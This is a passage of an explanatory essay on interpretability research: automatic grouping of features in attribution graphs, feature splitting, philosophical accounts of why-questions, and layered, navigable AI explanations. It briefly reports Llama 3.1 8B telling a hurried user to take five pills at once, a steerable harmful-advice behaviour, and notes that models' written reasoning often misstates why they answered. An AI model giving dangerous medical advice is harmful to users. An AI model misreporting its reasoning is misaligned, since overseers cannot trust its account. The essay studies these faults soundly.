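Birardi and Paulo vary the prompt by having a language model write four or five short sentences about the same concepts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and record where in each sentence a feature is most active. In Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, one feature was a "say 'capital'" feature, although it looked like a feature for the word "is" because it was most active there in a sentence about Dallas. In the other sentences it was also strongly active on "the" and "as" when the next word was "capital". Fixed rules then use these patterns to name and group features, so a researcher who disagrees with a grouping can trace the rule that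 produced it.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare neurons, rather than learned features, by what activates them and what effects they have. (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already used neurons to reproduce one of the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with similar results.) For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next word. These contributions make up the neuron's attribution profile.

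ADAG gives each pair of neurons one similarity score for their causes and another for their effects, then combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. If two neurons respond to the same words but favour different answers, they might score 0.9 for causes and 0.1 for effects. Their ordinary average would be 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, so ADAG will tend to put them in different groups. This helps with steering, because neurons with opposite effects can cancel out when someone steers the whole group. With this rule, at most 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods.

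Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to describe and group a graph's features. GPT-5 mini describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the outputs it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups. It assigns the remaining features in batches, and finally merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

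| Method | Basis for grouping | Model | Result on questions about capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Whatever suits the claim | Gemma 2 2B | 21 features in 5 groups for Dallas; 38 of 49 swaps worked |
| Birardi and Paulo | Responses to varied prompts | Gemma 2 2B | 458 of 1,182 features in 8 groups for Dallas; 40 of 49 swaps worked |
| Arora and colleagues | Causes and effects | Llama 3.1 8B | Switching off one group changed "Austin" to "Texas" |
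| Patel and colleagues | Descriptions of features | Gemma 2 2B | Found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts |

### How good are the automatic groups?

The numbers in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. In the swaps, Birardi and Paulo took questions about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". Random features never worked, and the most influential features worked for only 6 states. The method's groups did about as well as groups made by people, although the human groups supplied only the Texas half of each swap because people had annotated only Texas.

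A swap counted as successful if any of several combinations of groups produced the right answer, and some combinations included features for the answer itself. Switching on "say Austin" features can make a model say "Austin" whether or not it has worked out the state. The results therefore show that the labels identify features with the expected effects, but they are weaker evidence for the two-step explanation than a swap of Texas alone. Success also varied by subject. The method redirected 78% of answers about who wrote a book but only 19% of those about painters' first names, and Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the groups, the graphs or the transcoder is responsible.

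Arora and colleagues switched off groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. The two-step explanation would predict this answer if the model found the state but not its capital. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City". This group combines the city with the state, so it can't show how the model gets from one to the other. The researchers chose the number of groups, 64, in advance, and a different number might have separated Dallas from Texas.

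The score of 97 out of 100 also calls for some caution. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the model's most likely answers, and it presumably knows that Dallas is in Texas, so it has reason to look for a Texas group. Patel and colleagues did show that suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely. But an expected step is easier to find than an unexpected one, and in arithmetic the labels were too coarse to capture even steps that researchers already knew about.

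They also compared their automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model was given a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and had to identify the feature that belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method, which groups features by the similarity of their descriptions. A person might group features with different descriptions because they play the same role on that prompt. When the language model instead had to pick out the texts that activated a group, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

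Automation makes it practical to look for things that nobody has thought to ask about. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups of features for rivers were active, although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already representing a river before it named one.

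### What the groups leave out

Birardi and Paulo's method left 724 of the 1,182 features (61%) in the Dallas graph ungrouped. They measured the loss in two ways. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, with more weight for nodes that influence the answer more. Replacement is the share of the influence from prompt to answer that passes through grouped features. The automatic groups scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, and the human-made groups scored 0.70 and 0.30. A diagram can therefore include most of the important inputs and still miss much of the prompt's influence on the answer.

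Researchers simplifying a circuit have no obvious point at which to stop removing detail. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph to 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, 55 nodes with 0.70 and 27 nodes with 0.58. They made the 55-node setting their default because it kept graphs manageable while preserving the important paths. They chose not to measure how much their final diagrams explain, because these often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem.

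The graphs are also incomplete. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the activity it failed to reconstruct appears only as error nodes. The original graphs don't explain attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, now offers graphs that include attention for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Researchers exclude some features by rule. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini not to make groups for uninformative patterns such as punctuation and very common words. Birardi and Paulo exclude features whose role or name is inconsistent across their test sentences. These rules make diagrams easier to read, but using them means assuming that the excluded features don't matter to the behaviour someone wants to explain.

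Arora and colleagues' study of harmful medical advice shows why this assumption is risky. They examined a prompt in which a user calls the model's advice "ridiculous" and says that he has five pills left over, can't remember which to take next, and is in a hurry. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes told him to take all five at once, and 28% of its answers in their tests were harmful. The researchers divided the neurons involved into 20 groups and changed the strength of each group.

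One group of 23 neurons responded to the word "ridiculous". Doubling its activity raised the share of harmful answers to 90%, and switching it off reduced the share to 12%. Someone summarising this prompt would mention the pills and the hurry but could easily leave out the insult. Switching off another group reduced harmful answers to zero. Its automatic label was "urgent medication reminders", but it was active mainly at the last position before the reply, and the researchers think it helped the model follow instructions in general. A method that kept only features related to the topic might have discarded both groups. ADAG kept them because it assigns every neuron in the graph to a group.

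A fault can therefore lie in what a summary leaves out. An engineer could check for this by keeping the grouped features unchanged and replacing the rest with values from other prompts, much as causal scrubbing does. If the fault disappears, the groups don't fully explain it. This check would miss a fault that depends on a feature being inactive, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write while its "can't answer" features were inactive.

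### Why features have no natural size

The features that these explanations are built from also vary with the size of the dictionary, which is the set of learned features. A larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew.

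A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Training penalises the use of many features at once. A dictionary could represent New York with one feature for US cities and another for New York, but the penalty is smaller if a single New York feature also carries the information that New York is a US city. If the same happens with Los Angeles, the general feature may come to mean "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A researcher who labelled it "US cities" would wrongly expect it to be active on every US city.

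The explanation also depends on the type of dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through seven features, all for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides how the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in the longer version. If the original model does this too, the shorter path misrepresents it.

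Researchers choose how finely to divide a network's activity, but the choice isn't just a matter of taste, because they can test whether a particular division predicts what happens when they intervene on the network. A smaller dictionary would give more general features but capture less of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues think researchers probably need dictionaries that contain both general and specific features.

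One possibility is Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, which are dictionaries trained at several sizes at once. For example, training might require the first 1,000 features to reconstruct the model's activations by themselves, then the first 10,000, and then all 100,000. The smallest set has too few features to give every city its own, so training favours a general feature for US cities that includes New York. The larger sets can then add a feature for New York while the general feature continues to include it.

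A simple test of whether this works is to check if a feature in one of the smaller sets is active on all twelve "during" prompts. A dictionary that passed would still not provide every grouping a researcher needs, because its general features are the ones that help most with reconstructing activations across many texts, and a particular question may call for a different grouping. "Digital" mattered in the acronym only because it starts with D, but in a sentence about cameras its meaning would matter, and the same features might belong in a different group.

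## What a further why-question asks for

If we are told that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" because it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas, we can ask why it worked that out, and then ask "why?" about the reply. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Lipton calls this the why regress. His example starts by asking why the same side of the moon always faces the earth. The answer is that the moon takes as long to spin once on its axis as to orbit the earth. We can then sensibly ask why those two periods are equal, which is a different question and needs a different answer.

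Lipton argues that the regress of why-questions is harmless. The moon's equal periods of rotation and orbit explain why people see only one side of it, even to someone who has no idea why the periods are equal. An explanation can therefore provide understanding without itself being explained. Lipton uses this point to test theories of explanation. The theory that explaining something means making it familiar fails if it implies that only familiar things can explain, because the equal periods would then explain nothing until someone had explained them too. The theory that an explanation gives information about causes passes, because one can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C.

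A high-level explanation of a network can therefore be good before anyone finds the circuit behind it. It still has to be true, and the behaviour it explains may be weak evidence for it. Suppose the small adding network described earlier has a fault. It should output h1 = x + y + z, but the weight from y to h1 is 0 instead of 1, so h1 = x + z. The other neuron, h2 = x + y − z, works normally and still has no effect on the output. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 4 instead of 6. The explanation is that it left out the second number, but a network that doubled the second number would also output 4. The input (1, 5, 3) distinguishes the two explanations, because the faulty network outputs 4 again and the doubling network would output 10.

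### Four ways to take "why?"

A user who learns that the network left out the second number might ask "why?" and mean any of four things.

| What the user wants | A possible reply | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier cause | The second number was 0 in every training example | Efficient |
| A finer mechanism | The neuron that feeds the output receives nothing from y | Efficient |
| A purpose | An engineer deleted the connection to make the network smaller | Final |
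| Why the answer is an answer | The missing number was 2, which is the difference between 6 and 4 | None |

The replies about training and about the engineer are based on different histories, but each would be a sensible reply to someone. Only the reply about the mechanism moves from a coarse explanation to a finer one.

The names in the last column come from Aristotle's four kinds of cause, which Miller recommends as one way to sort explanations. One can explain why a pen contains ink by citing the material that stops the ink leaking out (a material cause), the fact that it is a pen and pens contain ink (formal), the person who filled it (efficient) or the use of pens for writing (final). Miller applies the scheme to his imaginary program that classifies arthropods. Explaining why it put a picture in one group rather than another usually requires a formal cause, and explaining why it counted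 eight legs rather than six requires an efficient one.

The scheme is good at picking out purposes, but it doesn't separate history from mechanism. The person who filled the pen and the procedure for counting legs are both efficient causes, but the person acted before anyone asked about the pen, while the procedure is part of how the program classifies the picture. Miller notices the difference in one case, where a user asks the program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. He points out that this question is about how the program learned the fact, so the explainer needs a model of the learning as well as of the classification.

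People often ask for a purpose because they are used to explaining things that somebody designed. Miller cites Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?", which physics answers for the roundness of planets, and "what for?", which the designers' intentions answer for the roundness of ball bearings. Nobody chose the individual weights of a trained network, so intentions often can't answer "what for?" there. But a part can still have a function within a circuit. For example, one kind of attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, which lets an induction head find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This answer moves from fine to coarse because it explains what one part does by what the whole circuit does.

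In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) builds the ambiguity into his definition of a why-question, which consists of a topic, a set of contrasting alternatives and a relevance relation. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Someone who asks why a conductor in a power station has warped may want to know the events that led up to it, such as moisture condensing in the switches. If she already knows those, she may be asking about the standing conditions that gave them this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. If she mistakenly believes the warping has a function, she may want to know what it is for.

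Asking for a purpose can also lead back to the fact first asked about. In a story by van Fraassen, a guest learns that the length of a tower's shadow is due to its height. A maid later tells him that the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace.

### Why is that the answer?

In Oxford University Press's *What are we asking when we ask why?*, a parent tells a child that the lights came on because she flipped the switch, and the child asks "why?". He may want to know why she flipped it, or why flipping it is the reason the lights came on.

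Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, calls a reason why something happened a first-level reason, and calls a reason why a first-level reason counts as a reason a second-level reason. For example, Jill throws a rock at a window, and Joan catches the rock. Joan's catch is a first-level reason why the window is intact. Jill's throw is a second-level reason, because the catch would have made no difference if Jill hadn't thrown the rock. The throw isn't a first-level reason, since nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock at it.

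The faulty network is similar. The weight of 0 is a reason the output was 4 rather than 6, but only because the second number wasn't 0. Given (1, 0, 3), the same network correctly outputs 4. Yet the second number being 2 isn't a reason the network output 4, since it would have output 4 whatever that number was.

Skow thinks laws of nature are second-level reasons too. Suppose a rock hits the ground at 4.4 metres per second because someone dropped it from a height of 1 metre. The law relating speed to height, s = √(2dg), is the reason why that height led to that speed. People asked about the speed often give both the height and the law. Skow thinks this is a good response because it also answers an obvious follow-up question, but he thinks only the height answers the original question. *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions* (2022) objects that his argument depends on a separate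 assumption, that only first-level reasons can be part of an answer. Someone deciding what to ask next doesn't need to settle this dispute, because asking why the rock fell from that height is still different from asking why the height mattered.

A finer mechanism sometimes shows why the first answer explains the event. The wiring behind the switch explains why flipping it turns on the lights. But the law of falling bodies does the same for the rock without describing any smaller parts, so the answer to such a question isn't always more detailed.

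### From the wrong total to the training data

An engineer who keeps asking for the mechanism of the faulty network would get answers like these:

1. Why did the network output 4 rather than 6? It left out the second number.
2. Why did it leave out the second number? The neuron that feeds the output, h1, receives nothing from y.
3. Why does h1 receive nothing from y? The weight between them is 0.
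4. Why is the weight 0?

Each answer up to the weight adds information. The network could have left out the second number, y, because y never reached it. In that case h2 would have been 1 − 3 = −2, but it was 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so y reached the network and was missing only from h1. The engineer can then test whether the weight is responsible by changing it. With a weight of w, the output for (1, 2, 3) is 4 + 2w, so a weight of 0.5 gives 5 and a weight of 1 gives the correct total, 6.

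The question of why the weight is 0 can't have an answer of the same kind, because the network contains nothing smaller than a weight. (A question about the chip that stores it would be about the hardware.) The answer has to come from the network's training. Training typically adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. If the error measure is the square of the difference between the output and the correct total, a small change in this weight affects it at a rate of

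2 × (output − correct total) × y

If y was 0 in every training example, this rate was always 0, so training never changed the weight. A weight that started at 0 would have stayed at 0.

This explains where the fault came from, but it adds nothing to the account of how the network gets 4 from (1, 2, 3). If an engineer had set the weight to 0 by hand, the network would get 4 in exactly the same way. The question is now about the network's history rather than its parts. Explanations of that history can also be coarse or fine. "It was never trained on an example in which the second number mattered" is a coarse explanation of the weight, and the calculation above is a finer one.

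Researchers can study how real networks developed, too. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a method for tracing a single attention head, neuron or feature to the training examples that most influenced what it does. When the researchers removed the most influential examples, at most 10% of the training data, induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token were much slower or less likely to develop. Patching activations in the finished model couldn't have provided this evidence, because it would have shown only what the heads do now.

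A causal history has no natural end. The engineer could ask why the second number was always 0 in the examples, then why someone chose those examples, and so on. Lipton points out that most of an event's causal history doesn't explain it in a given context. In his example, the Big Bang is part of the causal history of a student's late essay but doesn't explain why it was late.

### When an answer goes deeper

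An answer can mention smaller parts of a network without giving a finer explanation of the same thing. Three conditions are reasonable:

- It must account for the coarser answer. If the finer answer is true, and the rest of the network is as described, the coarser one should follow.
- It must keep the same contrast. If the original question was why the output was 4 rather than 6, the finer answer must still bear on that difference.
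- It must be possible to test it by an intervention.

The weight of 0 meets all three conditions. Suppose the engineer had instead been told that the network left out the second number because h2 was 0. h2 was 0, and it is part of the network, but this doesn't account for the coarser answer, because the network still ignores the second number and outputs 4 if she sets h2 to 8.

The engineer might hear that the output was 4 because the weight from x to h1 is 1. Setting this weight to 0 would change the output to 3, so it helps explain why the network output 4 rather than 3. But a network that adds correctly has the same weight, so the weight can't explain why this one output 4 rather than 6. The explanation addresses a different contrast from the one she asked about, and she may not notice because every statement she heard was true.

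Or she might hear that the network has a tendency to neglect second numbers. This would account for the coarser answer and keep the contrast, but it would give her nothing to change except the neglect she is trying to explain. Lipton calls this a "dormative virtue" explanation, after the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. A label on a group of features can have the same defect if it only restates the output the group promotes.

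A testable answer may fail its test, as the explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals partly did. It's worth testing an answer before asking the next question, because a further "why?" takes the previous answer for granted. In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises only for people who already accept that its topic is true. Someone who believes that Llama-2-7B ranked 110 cm above 1.2 m by comparing the numerals may ask how it compares them. If the model just picked whichever quantity came second, that question has no correct answer, but a search for the responsible circuit might still find something that looks like an answer.

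Miller discusses James Overton's view that a scientific explanation linking two levels must refer to every level in between. This seems too strict for the adding network. An engineer could go directly from "it left out the second number" to the weight of 0, because she can see at once how the weight causes the omission. In a language model with billions of weights, she would usually need the intermediate levels to check that the finer answer accounts for the coarser one.

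### Opening one part of a diagram

A reader often wants more detail about only one part of an explanation. Lobski and Zanasi (2022), in *String Diagrams for Layered Explanations*, give a mathematical way to describe that part in finer detail while leaving the rest unchanged. In a string diagram, boxes stand for processes, and the wires between them stand for what passes from one to another. Lobski and Zanasi divide the diagram into regions, each at one level of description, and call a finer region between two coarser ones a window. A boundary between regions stands for a translation to a finer or coarser level.

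On their definition, an explanation has the same inputs and outputs as the process it explains, and three further conditions apply:

- The process belongs entirely to one level.
- Every step of the explanation belongs to a lower level.
- The rules of the system allow someone to get from the process to the explanation, or the reverse. This ensures that the explanation is relevant.

Lobski and Zanasi illustrate this with a reaction in which glucose and ATP, a molecule that supplies energy to cells, turn into glucose-6-phosphate, ADP and a hydrogen ion. At the highest level, these are just names. A lower level represents each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and the lowest lets molecules break into fragments. To explain the reaction, one translates the names into graphs, splits the molecules, recombines the fragments and translates the results back into names. Lobski and Zanasi admit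 that their diagram of these steps isn't very explanatory in the ordinary sense, because one step in the middle is still a "black box". But someone could open that box to show atoms exchanging electrons without redrawing the rest.

Lobski and Zanasi (2026) later reworked the example in *Layered Monoidal Theories I*. The lowest level now has rules for detaching electrons and breaking bonds. These rules and their opposites allow every rearrangement that preserves matter and charge, whether or not it happens in nature. A separate level describes the reactions that do occur, and the explanation uses both levels. The distinction between what is possible and what occurs also matters for a network, because an engineer can steer it into states that no input would produce.

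The 2022 definition leaves out the contrast. If someone used it to explain how the faulty network produced 4, a window showing x and z arriving at h1 could satisfy the definition without showing that y should have arrived too. The diagram also can't establish that a translation between levels is correct for a trained network. Interchange interventions are used to test that.

Lobski and Zanasi also describe functional explanations, which justify a low-level process by passing through a higher level and back. In their system, one can always open a window on a high-level process, but a functional explanation is not guaranteed to exist. The adding network gives a reason to expect this difference. One can always ask how the network reaches its total, but h2 may have no function, because it has no effect on the output.

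## Whether explanations should open from coarse to fine

An explanation is navigable if a reader can ask "why?" about each answer and get a more detailed one. A rejected loan applicant might first learn that her income counted against her, then how much it counted, and then how the lender's system arrived at that figure. Several researchers have proposed that AI systems should give navigable explanations, and some have built systems that do.

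### Drilling down until satisfied

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) argue that a complete account of what a deep network did with one input would be too complicated to follow, but any simpler account is less faithful. If a developer explains the network with a simpler model, users can't tell whether that model leaves out something important. Weld and Bansal propose making the explanation interactive, so that users can "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding".

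They list seven things a user might do after hearing a first explanation:

- Ask why the system didn't give some other answer.
- Ask for more detail, perhaps only about certain cases, such as women over 50.
- Ask what made the system believe something. It could reply with the training examples that most influenced the decision.
- Ask what small change to the input would change the output.
- Add a concept to the explanation, or remove one.
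- Edit the input and see what happens to the output and the explanation.
- Correct the model.

Weld and Bansal use "drilling down" to mean much more than moving from coarse to fine. Only a user who asks for more detail is seeking a finer explanation of the same thing. Asking about another answer changes the contrast, and a user who asks for training examples is asking about the model's history.

They illustrate the idea with an imagined conversation about a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. It correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the explanation makes the user suspect that the classifier relied on the background. She asks for the training images that most influenced the decision. Some of them also contain sea anemones, though the classifier seems to be recognising a clownfish too. She then removes the background from her picture and runs the classifier again. This last step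 is a good test of her suspicion, even though she never looks at the network's features or circuits.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. One component would generate theories to explain data, and a neural network called the inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. An explanation would begin as a summary, and a person or another AI could ask for a "deep dive" into why each argument is justified, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

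The theories would be sparse causal models, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. They would also introduce abstractions, partly because the system would favour compact theories and partly because computing power is limited. Bengio and colleagues compare this with the sciences. The equations of quantum physics require too much computation to apply to large molecules, so a system with limited computing power would do better to use chemistry for those and biology for large biological systems. The coarser theories require less computation, but they are less accurate and apply to fewer cases.

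Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to "query deeper into any part of a high-level justification". This is an objective in a research plan, and they don't claim to have achieved it. They also expect the inference machine's quick answers to remain mostly uninterpretable, much as a physicist can judge roughly how water will flow without being able to say how she reached the answer, even if she knows the relevant theory.

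Opening one of these explanations would therefore reveal more about why something happens in the world, but not necessarily more about how the network reached its answer. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), similarly distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?" Scientist AI's theories could help with the second question, but an engineer who wants to know why the system made a mistake is asking the first kind.

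### Why Bobby tracks down a dandelion

*Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) describes a small working system whose explanations open from coarse to fine. The system learns when one living thing would track down another. The researchers gave it facts, such as that Bobby is a rabbit, and rules for reasoning about them. They also gave it examples, such as that Bobby would track down a dandelion but not the reverse. From these it learned that carnivores track down herbivores and herbivores track down plants.

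A user can ask for a global explanation, which gives the learned rules that define "tracks down", or a local one, which applies a rule to a single case. For example, Bobby tracks down the dandelion because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then drill down by asking why Bobby is a herbivore, and learn that he is a rabbit and rabbits are herbivores. She can go no further once she reaches a fact that the researchers supplied, though she can still ask for a picture. She can also go back up a step.

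The system can do this because a logic program reaches its conclusions in nested steps. To prove that Bobby tracks down the dandelion, it has to prove that he is a herbivore, which it does using the fact that he is a rabbit. Finzel and colleagues store these steps as a tree and put the word "because" between each conclusion and the steps below it. Each finer answer therefore always explains the coarser one, and both are faithful to what the program did.

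A neural network doesn't produce a proof that someone could store. Finzel and colleagues hope to explain deep networks with learned logical rules, but the tree would then describe the network only approximately, even though it would record the rules exactly. Their method also builds trees only for positive examples, so a user who asks why the dandelion wouldn't track down Bobby has no proof to open. They had not yet tested the system on users.

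### Folding up written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before answering, sometimes in tens of thousands of tokens. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns this text into a hierarchy. The tool splits the text at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often signal a change of approach. A language model then groups the pieces into blocks for activities such as dividing up the problem, abandoning a failed approach or checking a result. A reader sees the blocks first and can open one to see the smaller steps inside, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation.

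Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on 130 pieces of reasoning. GPT-5.4 had labelled the structure of each piece and inserted errors, and people had reviewed the results. With five language models doing the grouping, the tool gave blocks the right type 75% of the time on average, so a reader who opens a block labelled as a check will sometimes find something else.

The tool also looks for errors, which could help readers choose which blocks to open. With the best model, it found 80% of all inserted errors but only 48% of the logical ones, and with the worst model, 26% of the logical ones. Readers who relied on its warnings would skip many of the blocks they most needed to open.

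This hierarchy organises what the model wrote, which is often an inaccurate account of why it gave its answer. Opening a block shows more of that text and never the network itself. The tool can still help someone check whether a long argument is sound, since soundness doesn't depend on what produced the argument.

### How far students opened an explanation

Conati, Barral and colleagues (*Toward Personalized XAI*, 2019) tested layered explanations on students who were using a tutoring program to learn an algorithm. If a student's actions resembled those of earlier students who had learned little, the program gave her a hint, such as to use the reset button less.

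The student could then open three "why" pages, which explained why she had received the hint, why the program predicted that she would learn little, and why it used the rules behind that prediction. From the second page, she could open others on how the program had calculated her scores and how it had chosen the hint, and from there a page on how it had ranked that hint. In one example, the student's actions matched rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383 for the group that learned little, which gave her a score of about 0.31 for that group. Her score for the group that learned more was 0.

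Even though this program used explicit rules, dividing its workings into levels was hard. The researchers had hoped to give each element of the process its own page, but that made the explanation too fragmented. They also left out how the program discovered its rules, because the algorithms were too complicated.

The study had 72 participants, but 25 never received a hint, so the researchers left them out. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. Six of the 30 never opened one, mostly because they found the hints clear enough or didn't want them. The other 24 opened explanations for three-quarters of their hints on average. They spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint on the explanations, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. The first two "why" pages received about two-thirds of the visits. Nobody opened the deepest page, which covered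 ranking, and only one student pressed a button to say she would have liked to know more.

The 24 students who opened explanations trusted the hints more than the 17 without explanations did, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. But they didn't learn significantly more, achieving 49% of the improvement available to them compared with 45% for the others (p = 0.7). They also didn't report a significantly better understanding of why they had received their hints.

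More trust without a clear gain in understanding is a warning sign of over-reliance, though the trust may have been deserved here, because an earlier study had found that the hints helped students learn. The comparison is also imperfect because it leaves out the six students who opened nothing, while the group without explanations probably included some who would have done the same. The study compared layered explanations only with no explanations, so it can't show whether the layers worked better than a single page would have.

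### The argument for navigable explanations

The case for building explanations that open from coarse to fine is roughly this:

1. People need different amounts of detail, and one person may need more as she learns.
2. People who aren't specialists can begin only with a coarse explanation.
3. Each coarse answer can be opened into a finer one that accounts for it.
4. Explanations should therefore let a reader start coarse and ask for finer detail about any part.

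The first premise has good support. Conati's students differed widely in how much they wanted to read. Explanations made the hints less confusing for strong readers but tended to make them more confusing for weak ones. Martens and colleagues point out that detail useful to developers may overwhelm other users, while a simplified version may not satisfy regulators. But *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites one in which a balance of coarse and fine detail improved people's understanding of a model's predictions, so a single well-chosen level may be enough for some purposes.

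The second premise is too strong, because a beginner can also start with a single example, as the user in the conversation about the fish did. Full detail can still be a bad place to start. In the user study reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found a description of a model's architecture hard to understand and, despite all its detail, not detailed enough. A weaker claim is enough for the argument, namely that a coarse answer is usually a good starting point for non-specialists.

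The third premise is true of Finzel's logic program because of how the program works. For a neural network, researchers have to establish it case by case, by checking that the finer answer accounts for the coarser one, keeps the same contrast and holds up under an intervention. The two-step explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin comes close, since it opens into groups of features and then into individual ones. But it covers only one prompt and took a great deal of work to produce.

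Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require readers to open the right parts and understand what they find. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) notes that interactive explanations offer richer information but don't guarantee understanding, and the 2024 survey reports mixed findings on whether they improve understanding. The argument therefore supports making finer levels available more strongly than it supports expecting people to understand more as a result.

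### When the levels don't fit together

A network's parts may not form a neat hierarchy. The same features can contribute to two different steps, and a shortcut can bypass both. Some features don't belong to any group, so a reader who opens every box in the diagram will still miss them. Bengio and colleagues' comparison with the sciences also suggests that if a coarse theory is only approximately true, the finer theory will sometimes contradict it.

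Better presentation could address some of this. Two boxes in a diagram can share features, and another box can hold whatever remains unexplained. In the automatic grouping of the Dallas graph, that box would have been large. The reader couldn't open it, but she would know the explanation was incomplete. A coarse answer could also come with the range of cases in which it matches the finer one.

A harder problem is that several high-level explanations can fit the same network. Each could have its own orderly set of finer levels, and a reader who starts with one might never learn of the others. Orderly finer levels are therefore no evidence that an explanation is the only one that fits.

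### Looking in the wrong branch

Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that rejects a woman's loan application. It tells her that she would have got the loan if her income had been higher than $3,000, she had been in her job ten years longer and the loan had been $100,000 smaller. It deliberately leaves out another true explanation, that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

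If she could open the first explanation, she might learn exactly how the system weighed her income and her time in the job, and every answer might be accurate. But she would never find out about the discrimination, because it isn't a finer detail of anything she was told. A summary can also hide a fault without anyone intending it to. For example, a summary of the prompt about leftover pills would hide one if it omitted the user's insult.

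Weld and Bansal's other follow-ups would let the applicant change "female" to "male" and resubmit the application, but only if she thought of it and the bank allowed it. A better safeguard would be for the explainer to try a fixed set of changes for every decision, including changes to sex and place of birth, and report any that altered the outcome, whether or not the main explanation mentioned those attributes.

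### Faults that show only in the detail

Some faults are found only because someone looks at the details without a particular question in mind. Weld and Bansal describe a model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model added up 56 components, each showing the effect of one factor or a pair of factors, and a doctor could inspect each component as a graph. In one graph, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk.

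A doctor would find this odd, since asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. The researchers concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they typically received prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was highly accurate on test data, but it would have badly underestimated the risk to an asthma patient who hadn't had that treatment. A doctor who started with a summary such as "the model estimates risk from age and medical history" would have had no reason to ask about asthma. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was also found by searching through individual features, before anyone had a high-level explanation to start from.

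These cases count against making engineers begin with coarse explanations, but not against giving such explanations to readers, because people can explain a fault in a different order from the one in which they discovered it. Once the researchers had found the problem, they could tell a hospital that the model treated asthma as protective. A doctor who doubted this could open the claim to see the graph, and then the patient data behind it.

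The pneumonia model had few enough components for a person to inspect them all. Nobody can do that with millions of features, so even an engineer who starts at the fine level needs a way to choose which ones to examine. Ranking them, as the OpenAI researchers did, requires an assumption about where the fault is likely to show.

### Answers made up on request

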